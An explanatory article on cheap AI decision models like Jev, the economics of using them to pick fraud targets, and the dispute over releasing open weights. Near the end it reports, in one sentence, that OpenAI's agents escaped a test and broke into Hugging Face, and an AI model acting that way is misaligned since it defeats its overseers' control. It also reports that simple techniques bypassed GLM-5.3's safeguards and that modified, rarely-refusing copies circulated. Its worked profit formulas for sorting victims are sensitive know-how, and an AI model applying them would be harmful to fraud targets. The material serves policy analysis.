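# Misuse of cheap AI decision models and the dispute over releasing model weights

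## What decision models are and how they are released

A decision model is an AI model that reads text and chooses from answers that a program has set beforehand. It doesn't write text. A company might use one to sort support tickets by department or flag odd-looking payments. The model returns a choice, a score or a probability, which ordinary software then acts on. The category got its name and most of its users in the autumn of 2026, after the startup TypeSafe AI launched a model called Jev at about four cents per million tokens. (A token is a word or part of one, and AI companies bill by the token.) Competitors released their own models within weeks, and some published the weights, the trained numbers that make a model work, for anyone to download.

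The low cost that makes decision models useful to a help desk could also help a fraudster choose targets from a list of a million strangers, or help a censor screen a country's messages. People therefore disagree about whether makers should release the weights. The worry about misuse rests mostly on argument and on what attackers have done with other callable models, meaning AI models that a program can query while it runs, so judging it depends heavily on what a decision model can and cannot do.

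### One request and its answer

Ordinary code makes decisions well when the data contains the answer in a clean form, such as whether a payment is over $1,000 or whether two customer numbers match. It fails on questions of language. Kerner (2026), in *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot*, gives the example of judging whether two donor records describe the same person. A programmer can use a decision model to make that judgement, and the part of the program that calls the model is its decision layer.

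The program sends a block of text, which TypeSafe calls the state, and one or more questions about it, each with its permitted answers. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, the front page of the company's documentation, lists three types of question. A choice question asks for one option from a list. A score question asks where the text falls on a scale whose levels the programmer has described in words. A yes/no question, which TypeSafe calls a "noul", asks how likely a statement is to be true, and the answer is a number between 0 and 1. The developer Willison (2026) reports in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that the name is short for Bernoulli, after the probability distribution for events with two possible outcomes.

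An unofficial Japanese guide, *Jev 図解ガイド*, reproduces the sample request from TypeSafe's quickstart. In it, a customer writes that they have tried for three days to connect a Stripe payments account without success, that they are losing sales as a result, and that help had better come soon. The program submits three questions about the message.

| Question | Type | Permitted answers | Jev's answer |
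|---|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this? | Choice | technical, billing, sales | technical 0.840, billing 0.159, sales 0.001; confidence 0.596 |
| How irritated is the customer? | Score | 0 calm, 1 unhappy but polite, 2 furious | 1.035; confidence 0.842 |
| Does the message convey urgency? | Yes/no | probability of yes | 0.999 |

The score falls between two levels because it is an average: multiply each level by the probability that the model gives it, and add up the results. The confidence figures take more explaining. Jev put 84% on "technical" and yet returned a confidence of only 0.596, so the two numbers must measure different things. The figures fit a standard formula from information theory:

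confidence = 1 − H / ln n, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here n is the number of options, pᵢ is the probability of each, and H, the entropy, measures how widely the probability is spread. Confidence is 1 when one option has all the probability and 0 when every option is equally likely. For the ticket, H is about 0.446 and ln 3 is about 1.099, so the formula gives a confidence of 0.594, which matches the reported figure to within rounding. One example does not prove that TypeSafe calculates confidence this way, but it does show that a programmer should not read the figure as the chance of being right.

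Jev answers all the questions in a request at once and independently, so twenty questions take about as long as one. TypeSafe advises programmers to ask narrow questions that a knowledgeable person could answer in a few seconds, and to combine the answers in code. To rate a startup's pitch, a program would request separate scores for market size, technical feasibility and differentiation, then weight them by its own formula. The program doesn't have to send Jev the formula or any indication of what the scores are for.

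### Why choosing costs less than writing

A chat model produces its answer one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through the network. A company that only wants a label pays for all of those passes. Witteveen (2026) points out in *Companies are paying LLMs to generate text for decisions* that the company also has to pay for software that turns the reply back into a label and handles replies where the model drifts from the format, adds commentary or refuses.

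A decision model gives probabilities for a set of options without generating text. Hume (2026), in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked*, sent Jev 10,000 requests to work out its design and concluded that the probabilities come directly from the model's internal representations, with no text in between. This is an outsider's inference, since TypeSafe has disclosed little, but the time saving is easy to reproduce. Witteveen reports that the developers of SemIf, a free project that reads option probabilities from an unmodified language model, answered 21 questions in about one second, compared with more than five seconds when they generated text instead.

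*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026), the launch post by TypeSafe's founder, lists Jev's price as $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output. It gives a range of $0.20 to $10 per million input tokens for existing language models, whose output tokens cost about five times as much. At these prices, Jev would process a million messages of 500 tokens each, questions included, for $21. A chat model that answered each message in 50 tokens would cost $150 at the bottom of the range and $7,500 at the top.

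Very cheap machine judgement was already on sale before Jev arrived, at prices below that range. Willison notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano costs $0.05 per million input tokens, and Jev's input price is just 16% lower. If Nano's output also costs five times its input, the same million messages would cost about $38, which is still more than with Jev.

The speed claims also need care, because Jev's advantage depends on which model it is compared with. Almeida gives a response time of 70 to 500 milliseconds, against 3 to 329 seconds for frontier models. Jev's times were measured mostly from laptops on the US West Coast, where TypeSafe runs its servers. In TypeSafe's own evaluations, Jev was up to 194 times faster and 445 times cheaper than language models. The speed gap is much smaller against a small, fast chat model. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a third-party explainer, includes a recorded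 example in which Jev triaged a support ticket in 0.45 seconds and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds. That threefold difference is far below 194, but it still matters for a program that makes millions of calls.

### What calibration adds

Cheap answers are of limited use to a program that cannot tell the good ones from the bad. Chat models will state a confidence on request, but as Hume observes, the statement is just more generated text, and nothing ensures that answers marked "90%" are right nine times in ten. When a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. TypeSafe trains directly for calibration with a method it calls Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions.

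A programmer can use the model's probabilities to set a threshold for acting on its answers. Suppose a misrouted ticket costs a company $5 in wasted time, and a person can check one for 50 cents. If the model's top answer has probability p, acting on it costs $5 × (1 − p) on average. That is less than the price of a check when p is above 0.9, so the program acts alone on those tickets and passes the rest to a person. In general, if a check costs c and an error costs L, the threshold is 1 − c/L. The program can also pass doubtful cases to a larger model instead of a person. According to Witteveen, Pydantic AI, a toolkit for building AI software, already splits work along similar lines, with Jev filling in the fixed fields and a language model handling anything that needs written text.

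All of this depends on p being accurate. If the model returns 0.95 on tickets where it is right only 80% of the time, each of those answers costs $1 on average, double the price of the check. The company finds out when customers complain. Almeida similarly argues that a model that gets 95% of cases right but cannot flag the other 5% has not automated the task, because somebody still has to check every case.

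The claim that Jev is well calibrated rests largely on TypeSafe's word. Five days after the launch, the company had published no model card (the usual fact sheet on a model's training and testing), no weights and no public benchmark scores, according to Botmonster Tech's *The Jev model writes no text and TypeSafe won't say how* (2026). Achint Srivastava, a Microsoft vice-president who led work on a competing model, said that both models were well calibrated even on benchmarks the companies had not trained against, according to Technopolis News' *Decision models go mainstream, from Azure to a two-person startup* (2026). His praise for a competitor carries some weight, though he was also promoting Microsoft's product.

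Almeida also writes that Jev cannot hallucinate, which is true only in the narrow sense that it cannot return anything outside the permitted list. It can still pick the wrong item with high confidence. According to the limits Botmonster Tech collected from TypeSafe's documentation, Jev also cannot count, compare dates or do arithmetic. Rao (2026) notes in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers* that a chat model's long reply often contains the reasoning behind it, while a decision model gives a reviewer only a number. A decision model also does not write emails or code or choose its own next step, so other software has to act on its answers, whether the purpose is good or bad.

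### The classifiers that came before

TypeSafe calls Jev the first "System One model", after the psychologists' term for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison prefers "decision model", which is now the more common term. Jev is a kind of text classifier, a program that assigns labels to text. Text classifiers have separated spam from real mail for decades, but the older ones needed a new set of labelled examples for every task, such as thousands of emails that people had marked by hand.

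Witteveen traces how that requirement weakened. In 2019 Yin and colleagues took models trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and used them to classify text with labels supplied at the time of use. To classify a news story, for example, the model judges whether "this text is about sport" follows from it. The method worked, and a Facebook model called bart-large-mnli became a common default for it. But such models were unreliable on subjects outside their training data, and many companies kept collecting labelled data.

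After that, the main change was in how much general text a model was trained on before being given a specific task. BERT, a Google model that served as the base for many classifiers, learned from about 3.3 billion words of text. For ModernBERT, which came out in December 2024, the figure was 2 trillion tokens. Stronger base models can handle a far wider range of questions typed in at the time of use, without anyone gathering examples first. This is the practical difference between Jev and a spam filter.

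Companies with large machine-learning teams still build small specialist models. Witteveen describes how engineers at LinkedIn trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a detailed product policy, used it to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and used that to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model, which now handles live recommendations. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, so their count roughly measures its size.) For many tasks, a developer with a credit card can now rent something comparable through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, and start using it the same day. The rented model may well be worse than LinkedIn's at LinkedIn's own task.

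### How quickly the models spread

TypeSafe opened early access to Jev on 15 September 2026, though Almeida's post is dated 14 September. The company soon had to pause its sign-up queue, and many people instead used Jev through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Developers published more than 3,000 code repositories exploring Jev within five days, according to Botmonster Tech. Vercel runs a similar service to OpenRouter, called AI Gateway. Its post *Jev is the fastest-adopted model in AI Gateway history* reports that nearly 13% of the service's paying teams used Jev within 24 hours, about twice the share for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

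Other companies quickly imitated Jev. Microsoft had Microsoft-Decision-1 on its Foundry platform and on OpenRouter by 13 October (Smith, 2026, *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model*). Less than a week later, *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)* (Zinner, 2026) compared Jev with four newer models: Microsoft's, Perplexity's Decider, and two versions of Clef from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. Kerner's survey of 19 October adds offerings from OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, and support for decision models at the data companies Databricks and Snowflake.

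By mid-November dozens of decision models existed, according to Technopolis News, and every hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, usually Amazon, Microsoft and Google) had its own. One Amazon engineer built a decision model in a weekend. The two founders of Sqwish, a British startup, were working on small language models when Jev appeared, and realised they could repurpose their design for the same job. Any advantage TypeSafe has does not seem to come from the basic idea. Almeida told the outlet that the hardest part was calibrating Jev's judgement with carefully adjusted synthetic data.

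Technopolis News also reports that decision models accounted for more than a quarter of all AI requests on Vercel's router in October, and that TypeSafe's models took more than 1.5 billion queries in a single week in November, by OpenRouter's count. Request counts can overstate how much these models are used. A program may make a hundred tiny decisions in the time a person spends on one long chat, so a quarter of requests could be a much smaller share of tokens or spending. If those 1.5 billion queries averaged 500 tokens each, the customers' bill for the week came to about $31,500 at Jev's list price. That is a modest sum for a popular AI product, because each query costs so little.

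### Closed and open-weight release

Jev is a closed model. Its weights stay on machines that TypeSafe controls, and customers send requests to the company's service, directly or through an intermediary. TypeSafe can log requests, turn customers away, change the model, raise the price or cut off access altogether. Customers do not have to buy hardware to run the model, but they must send their data to computers they do not control, and they cannot inspect the model or retrain its weights.

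People can also get some models through intermediary services. When TypeSafe paused its queue, people who wanted Jev went to OpenRouter. To vet all its users, a maker would need every such service to vet them too, or to pass on enough information for the maker to do it.

With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run them on a private machine and alter them. Users pay for hardware and electricity but no fee per request, and the text being judged never has to leave their premises, which may be the whole attraction for a hospital or a bank. Being able to alter the model also matters more than usual here, because small decision models can perform poorly without further training. Laya, a downloadable model of 421 million parameters built on ModernBERT, scores near chance on its developers' own benchmark before fine-tuning (further training on examples of a particular task)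 and substantially better afterwards. It answers a question in about 33 to 40 milliseconds on an Nvidia T4, a modest data-centre chip. That is faster than the best time TypeSafe quotes for Jev, though Jev's figure includes network time.

| Model | Maker | How users get it |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | TypeSafe AI | Closed: TypeSafe's service, Vercel, OpenRouter |
| Decisions API | OpenAI | Closed: OpenAI's service |
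| Microsoft-Decision-1 and 1.1 | Microsoft | Hosted: Foundry and Azure, with version 1 also on OpenRouter |
| Decider | Perplexity | Downloadable weights |
| d1-3B | Liquid AI | Downloadable weights |
| Strands Decider 2B | Amazon Web Services | Downloadable weights |
| Laya | Convai Innovations | Downloadable weights |

A maker cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can take down the download page, but existing copies will keep working. Publishing the weights may win the maker users and goodwill, and it lets outsiders test the model properly instead of guessing how it works from 10,000 requests. But the maker can no longer log how people use those copies, refuse their requests or shut the model off. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but enforcing it requires finding the person who broke it, which is hard when the model runs on a private machine and sends no data back to the maker.

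The two forms can also overlap. Any company may host an open-weight model and sell access to it. Like TypeSafe, the host can then keep records and close accounts, but a customer whose account it closes can download the same model and keep using it.

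## How cheap decisions change the economics of an attack

Criminals who attack strangers for money have to cover their costs. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but nobody can hold a million conversations, and most of those conversations would end without a payment. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, analysed the economics of this problem in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012). His later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, states the general condition that attackers need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of people they attack or an efficient way to find the people worth attacking in a very large population. Economic reasoning suggests that a cheap decision model might provide the second. How much it would help depends on which of the attacker's judgements it can make and how often it gets them wrong.

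### Which judgements a decision model can make

A fraudster with a long list of names has to decide whom to approach, and then which replies are worth hours of effort. Someone who has stolen a company's files has to find the few that are worth money. An intruder on a computer has to decide what to do next. These judgements all take a skilled person's attention, which limits how many attacks one group can run.

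Makers sell decision models for harmless versions of the same work. According to Smith, Microsoft built its model for routing, classification, prioritisation, verification and workflow control. Zinner describes using a model's answer to order a queue or choose a program's next action. Software can sort a queue of fraud targets in much the same way as a queue of sales leads.

Daly (2026), in *Stop asking the reasoning model to decide everything*, suggests that developers divide their work among code for what they know, retrieval for what they have learned, a fast model for judgement and a slower one for reasoning. An attacker's work divides in a similar way.

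| Judgement | What a decision model could do | What needs another tool or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worth approaching | Score each record against a fixed description | Writing the approach; finding facts that the record lacks |
| Which replies deserve effort | Estimate how likely a correspondent is to continue | Carrying on the conversation |
| What in stolen data has value | Label files by type or sensitivity | Adding up balances; working out how to exploit an unusual document |
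| What to do next on a machine | Pick from a list of actions written beforehand | Making a plan, writing code, coping when no listed action fits |

Herley's work covers the first two rows. The other two are inferences from what decision models do in ordinary software. The inference about stolen data seems fairly safe, because text classifiers are routinely used to label documents, and ordinary code can handle the arithmetic and date comparisons that Botmonster Tech lists among Jev's weaknesses. The last row is the most doubtful, because somebody has to write the list of actions, and an attack on an unfamiliar network may need one that isn't on it. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to plan and act over many steps, suits that job better. It could use a decision model for some of its smaller choices to save money.

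### Why false positives cost attackers money

Herley's 2012 paper starts with the question of why so many scam emails mention Nigeria. Of the scam emails catalogued on one website, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised fortune, and another 34% named a different West African country. Many people now associate Nigeria with this fraud, so a scammer who wanted more replies would do better to claim to be from somewhere else, such as Switzerland.

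Herley answers that the scammer doesn't want more replies. The labour begins when somebody replies, because each correspondent needs many messages and perhaps phone calls. A person who plays along for two weeks and then gets suspicious has used up that labour and paid nothing. Herley calls this person a false positive, a target who looked viable and wasn't. An absurd story about stolen millions puts off nearly everyone who would back out later, so the few people who still reply are the best prospects.

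This explanation of the emails has a gap, because Herley counted the emails scammers sent but had no data on which ones worked, as Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out. Beginners may be copying a cheap old format while a few better-run schemes make most of the money. The objection is weaker against the underlying economic argument, which requires only that contacting each person costs the scammer time or money and that most people never pay.

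If software could sort the replies cheaply, scammers would no longer need an implausible story to filter out people who are unlikely to fall for the scam. They could send a believable story, receive far more replies and pursue only the promising ones. People who now dismiss the email because its story is ridiculous would be at greater risk.

Herley expresses the attacker's position as a formula. With a term added for the cost of sorting, it reads:

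profit = N[dtG − (dt + (1 − d)f)C − c]

N is the number of candidates and d is the share of them who are viable, meaning that they would pay if approached. The hit rate t is the share of viable people whom the attacker picks out, and the false-positive rate f is the share of non-viable people picked out by mistake. G is the gain from a viable target, C is the cost of each approach and c is the cost of sorting one candidate. The first term in the brackets is income per candidate. The second is the cost of approaching everyone selected, rightly or wrongly. (Herley's own version takes G after deducting the cost of the approach and treats sorting as free.)

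An attacker who approaches everyone without sorting them first makes money only if the fraction of targets who would fall for the attack (d) is greater than the cost of approaching one target (C) divided by the gain from one success (G). Spam can meet that condition because C is close to zero. A fraud that needs hours of conversation with each target usually can't.

### An invented example

Suppose a fraudster has a list of a million people, of whom 1,000 (0.1%) are viable targets. Each viable target yields $500, and approaching a person costs $5. The sorting method picks out 80% of the viable targets and 1% of everyone else. The decision model's price is Jev's list price for reading 500 tokens, and all the other figures are invented.

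| Method | Sorting cost per person | False-positive rate | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach everyone | none | 100% | −$4,500,000 |
| Sort by hand | $1 | 1% | −$654,000 |
| Call a larger model | $0.01 | 1% | $336,000 |
| Call a decision model | $0.000021 | 1% | $346,000 |
| Call a more accurate decision model | $0.000021 | 0.1% | $391,000 |

With the decision model, the fraudster approaches 800 viable people and 9,990 others. The viable ones bring in $400,000, the 10,790 approaches cost about $54,000, and the sorting costs $21.

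Almost all of the improvement comes from replacing the person with a model of any kind. This fraud is profitable at any sorting price below about 35 cents, and chat models were cheaper than that long before Jev existed. Lowering the price from one cent to a fraction of a hundredth of a cent adds only $10,000. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% adds $45,000, so at this density of targets, accuracy should matter more to a criminal than a further fall in price.

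The accuracy assumed in the example is also optimistic. Herley measures a sorter by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen viable person above a randomly chosen non-viable one. In one version of his model, the two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width with different centres. To catch 80% of viable people at a false-positive rate of 1%, such a sorter would need to rank almost 99% of these pairs correctly. A sorter that ranked 95% correctly would make the most profit in this example, about $203,000, by catching about 57% of viable people.

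Tests on other tasks give only a rough idea of what decision models could achieve. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) used six decision models to look for errors in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. Only three could reach 80% on both precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases flagged). A fraudster could accept much lower precision. In the invented example, the scheme is profitable even though only about 7% of the people approached are viable. Spotting a failed booking in a log is also different from predicting who will send money to a stranger. Much of what makes someone viable, such as whether their bank will reverse a transfer, may not appear in the text.

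### When viable targets are rare

If the same 1,000 viable people are spread over a list of 100 million, the fraudster can still earn at most $400,000 at an 80% hit rate. Running a model on every name at one cent per call costs $1 million, so the attack loses money however accurate that model is. The decision model sorts the whole list for $2,100.

The fraud still loses about $4.6 million, because a false-positive rate of 1% now means a million wasted approaches. Using the decision model is profitable only if the rate is below about 0.08%, or one mistake in 1,270 people. Even a tester who saw no mistakes would need about 3,750 non-viable cases to be 95% confident that the true rate was under 0.08%, and Husain and Saha had 100 cases in total.

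Price matters most when targets are this rare, but the cheapest chat models cost only a little more than Jev. GPT-5 Nano would cost about $2,200 more than Jev for 100 million short judgements, based on the estimates in Parikh's *To Make, or to Buy* (2026). That difference hardly changes the accuracy required for a fraud with $400,000 at stake.

The gap can matter when the sorter is mediocre. Herley's bell-curve model lets an attacker choose how strict to be, and with rare targets the best policy is to pursue only the surest prospects. Applied to the invented fraud, with sorting at the decision model's price, it gives these profits:

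| Chance of ranking a viable person above a non-viable one | 1,000 viable in 1 million | 1,000 viable in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | $203,000 | $6,500 |
| 99% | $362,000 | $113,000 |

In the top right-hand case, the attacker reaches only about 35 of the 1,000 viable people, and a sorting cost above roughly $0.000086 per person eliminates the profit. Real requests can cost more. *What Is Jev? Why Is Everyone Crazy About It?*, from the newsletter Product with Attitude (2026), measured $0.000126 for a request with four questions, and at that price this fraud would lose about $4,000. The last drop in price can therefore determine whether an attack is profitable, but in this example the attacker has little to gain.

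Rare targets also bring long runs of failure. Herley considers an attacker who succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average and gains 1,000 times the cost of an approach from each success. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 approaches all fail, which would lose the attacker $20,000 at $20 each. The attacker can't easily tell bad luck from a bad plan. Someone with limited savings therefore has to choose targets more strictly than the profit formula implies, and passes over even more viable people. Cheaper sorting doesn't reduce this risk, because the money is spent on the approaches.

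Decision models may weaken another obstacle that Herley identified. An attacker used to need hundreds of examples of people who had paid to build an accurate sorter, but if targets were rare, the attacker couldn't find those people without one. A decision model can score people without any examples, so a newcomer could begin with something better than guesswork. But the newcomer still has to choose a cut-off, and Husain and Saha show why the usual 0.5 can fail. A model that gave every true case 0.40 and every other case 0.10 would separate them perfectly but flag none. Finding the right cut-off takes known outcomes, which remain scarce when only one person in 100,000 is viable.

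### Passing doubtful cases on

The threshold for support tickets described earlier was a simple use of Chow's reject rule from 1970. The rule sets out when a program should accept a model's answer and when to pass the case to a better, more expensive judge.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for yes/no questions. Let p be the probability that the answer is yes. Say that a wrong answer costs 1 and that passing the case on costs r, which is less than one half. Then the program should:

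- answer yes if p is above 1 − r
- answer no if p is below r
- pass the case on if p is between the two

If r is 0.2, the program answers yes above 0.8 and no below 0.2. It doesn't need an exact figure in either range, since 0.88 and 0.96, for example, lead to the same action.

The fraudster wastes $5 by approaching the wrong person and gives up $495 by ignoring a viable one. Suppose that, for $1, an assistant can correctly determine whether a person is viable. If the probability that a person is viable is p, consulting the assistant is worth 495p − 1 dollars on average, approaching at once is worth 500p − 5, and ignoring the person is worth nothing. The fraudster therefore does best by ignoring people when p is below about 0.2%, approaching them at once when it is above 80%, and consulting the assistant in between.

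This calculation depends on the model being well calibrated at very low probabilities, where few people test it. If the model returned 0.3% for people whose true chance was 0.1%, all of them would go to the assistant, at an average loss of about 50 cents each, or about $500,000 for a million people. The sample answers in TypeSafe and Parikh give probabilities to two or three decimal places, barely fine enough to express the lower threshold.

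Research on Chow's rule includes similar warnings. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which they never are in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule's balance is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes.

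Confident mistakes do the most damage, because they never reach the second judge. Churchill (2026), in *A 4B model caught every bad answer*, used a 4-billion-parameter open-weight model to discard bad answers before a paid quality check. On a small set labelled by people, the model caught every bad answer but also discarded half the good ones, each with a stated probability of at least 95%. A fraudster using a filter like that would lose half the viable targets and probably never find out, since nobody looks through the discards.

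When the probabilities are good enough, passing cases on to a larger model can make an attack profitable when neither model could do so alone. Parikh calls this arrangement a "decision hierarchy", by analogy with a computer's memory hierarchy, in which small, fast memory serves most requests and slower storage serves the rest. For the list of 100 million names, using only a decision model with a 1% false-positive rate loses $4.6 million, and a one-cent call for every name costs more than the fraud can earn. But if the decision model first cuts the list to about a million names, the one-cent calls cost only $10,000. If the larger model then keeps 80% of the viable people it sees and 1% of the others, the fraudster ends up with 640 viable targets, about 10,000 false positives and a profit of around $255,000. Very cheap decisions make the largest difference here, because they make the larger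 model affordable to use, though a very cheap chat model could also do the first pass.

The calculation assumes that the larger model is as accurate on the cases that fooled the smaller one as on other cases. If it kept 10% of the false positives instead of 1%, the profit would become a loss of about $195,000. This is a realistic worry because cases that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, tested combinations of eight language models on five benchmarks. Pairs in which a cheap model passed doubtful questions to a more expensive one beat the best single model for the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points. Allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points. In simulations, extra stages stopped helping when the confidence score reflected difficulty that the models shared, since the later models then got many of the same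 questions wrong. The benchmarks covered mathematics, general knowledge and programming, so they indicate how such pairs behave but don't predict how well one would choose victims. In *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025), the small model's answer stands only if its confidence estimate is stable enough as well as above the usual threshold.

### Costs the formula leaves out

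The formula assumes that every approach reaches its target, but spam filters stop messages, and phone companies and social networks close accounts. The formula also treats collecting the money as part of G. As Herley points out, criminals can steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts. A criminal who has a victim's banking password but can't make an irreversible transfer has spent money and gained nothing. In the million-person example, the fraud would lose money only if failures of delivery and collection removed more than about 86% of the income. The schemes with rarer targets would become unprofitable after a much smaller reduction.

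Herley treats the risk of arrest as negligible for internet attackers. Where that is wrong, the formula overstates profit, and accuracy becomes even more valuable because it reduces the number of people approached, each of whom is a possible witness. In the example, cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% reduces that number from 10,790 to about 1,800.

Defenders can also make the sorting harder by planting decoys, which are fake targets that look viable. Herley calculates that if a sorter ranks pairs correctly 90% of the time, making viable targets ten times rarer can cut the number of victims by a factor of 45 when targets are fairly common, and by a factor of 3,500 when they are already very rare. To eliminate the profit in the million-person example, defenders would need about 86,500 decoys, or 86 for every real target, and the model would have to select 80% of them. But each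 decoy would only have to look viable in the text that the model reads.

Finally, the formula doesn't apply to a government that screens its citizens' messages, because the government doesn't need to make a profit. Its main expense may be the screening itself. At Jev's list price, screening a billion messages of 500 tokens each would cost about $21,000. False positives would deter such a government less than they deter a fraudster, because they mostly harm the people whose messages it blocks.

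## The case for restricting open release

The main argument for restricting open release is that a maker loses control of a model once its weights are public. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the closed Claude models, considers this a reason for extra caution. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, he writes that makers can hardly enforce safeguards on open-weight models or see how people use them, and that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

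Training an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests isn't enough to prevent misuse, because users can change the weights. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and noted that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards, however well it resists manipulative prompts. Once one person has altered a model and shared it, anyone can download the altered copy. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that copies of the next version, GLM-5.3, altered so that they rarely refused, were online within days of its release.

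When a choice is irreversible, it can be worth paying to learn more before making it. Suppose that opening a model would bring benefits worth B, that there is a probability q that it would also cause harm H, and that H is larger than B. A test would reveal the harm but delay the release, at a cost of D. Releasing at once is worth B − qH on average. Testing first is worth (1 − q)B − D, since the maker would publish only a model that passed. Testing is therefore better when:

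q(H − B) > D

If releasing a model would bring $10 million in benefits but carry a 5% chance of $500 million in harm, a reliable test would justify up to $24.5 million in losses from delay, compared with releasing the model untested. If the possible harm were only $20 million, the test would justify at most $500,000. If the developer could recall the model, the harm would be limited, because the damage would stop growing soon after somebody noticed it. Without a recall, the harm includes everything attackers do with the model until it becomes obsolete. Irreversibility is therefore a strong reason to hold back a model only if the model could do severe damage, which is why much of the argument for restriction has been about hacking and biological weapons.

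### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments. Zhipu released the weights about two weeks after the launch.

*GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits (code that takes advantage of vulnerabilities) by itself. It had given the model only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A developer can give defenders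 a head start like this only while it controls who has the weights.

Vonk sets out the results of the two benchmarks, which Anthropic ran in isolated test environments:

| Test | Task | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build a complete exploit for a known bug in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Binary Exploitation | Take full control of how an open-source program runs | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% of 100 tasks |

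The two models performed too similarly on ExploitBench to rank. They succeeded in 12.2% and 13.7% of attempts, with 410 attempts each, and chance alone could easily produce that gap. Both usually failed, but a failed attempt does little to hinder an attacker when software can simply try again.

GLM-5.2 and an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, both scored zero on the second benchmark, and Anthropic interprets GLM-5.3's score of 4% as crossing a threshold. That score reflects four successes, which are weak evidence of a threshold. If GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were equally able and had four successes between them, GLM-5.3 would have all four about 6% of the time.

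Anthropic's researchers also tested the models on realistic work. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several unknown bugs and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, a smaller version called GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome bug into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of computing, which would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These sessions support the case for restriction better than the benchmark scores do, because they show how little skilled labour the models needed, and skilled labour limits how many attacks a group can run. However, those 20 minutes of attention came from professional security researchers, and a beginner might need much longer or fail.

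Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that none of them worked on Claude with its safeguards on. Claude's better result is partly due to its being closed, since some of the techniques need a kind of access that Anthropic's service doesn't offer. Their report concludes that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the hacking abilities available to malicious actors, but also that defenders can benefit from the same abilities.

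### Who gains from the warning

Anthropic sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk observes that the report ends with a request for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could be sincere and also convenient for Anthropic. He also notes that Anthropic describes the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" and leaves out the two weeks that Z.ai said it spent on safety work. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a broader charge from critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration. They argue that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest companies from competition.

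OpenAI's record is harder to explain by self-interest alone. In July OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, signed a letter with Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and dozens of other companies urging Washington not to restrict open-weight AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Yet *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that on 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

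Brockman's main example doesn't support the case for closed models very well. An article carried by traeai describes his warning that a recent break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, previewed what typical attackers would soon be able to do. OpenAI's own AI agents carried out the break-in after escaping from a test, even though OpenAI had control of their weights.

CAISI, which has no model to sell, supports part of Anthropic's finding. Its 17 September assessment called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date", but placed it about four months behind the best US models. GLM-5.3 scored 61.1% on ExploitBench, against 100% for the best US model. Vonk explains that CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits. The two assessments also compared GLM-5.3 with different models.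 Anthropic used one from the spring, so a tie with it is consistent with a lag of about four months.

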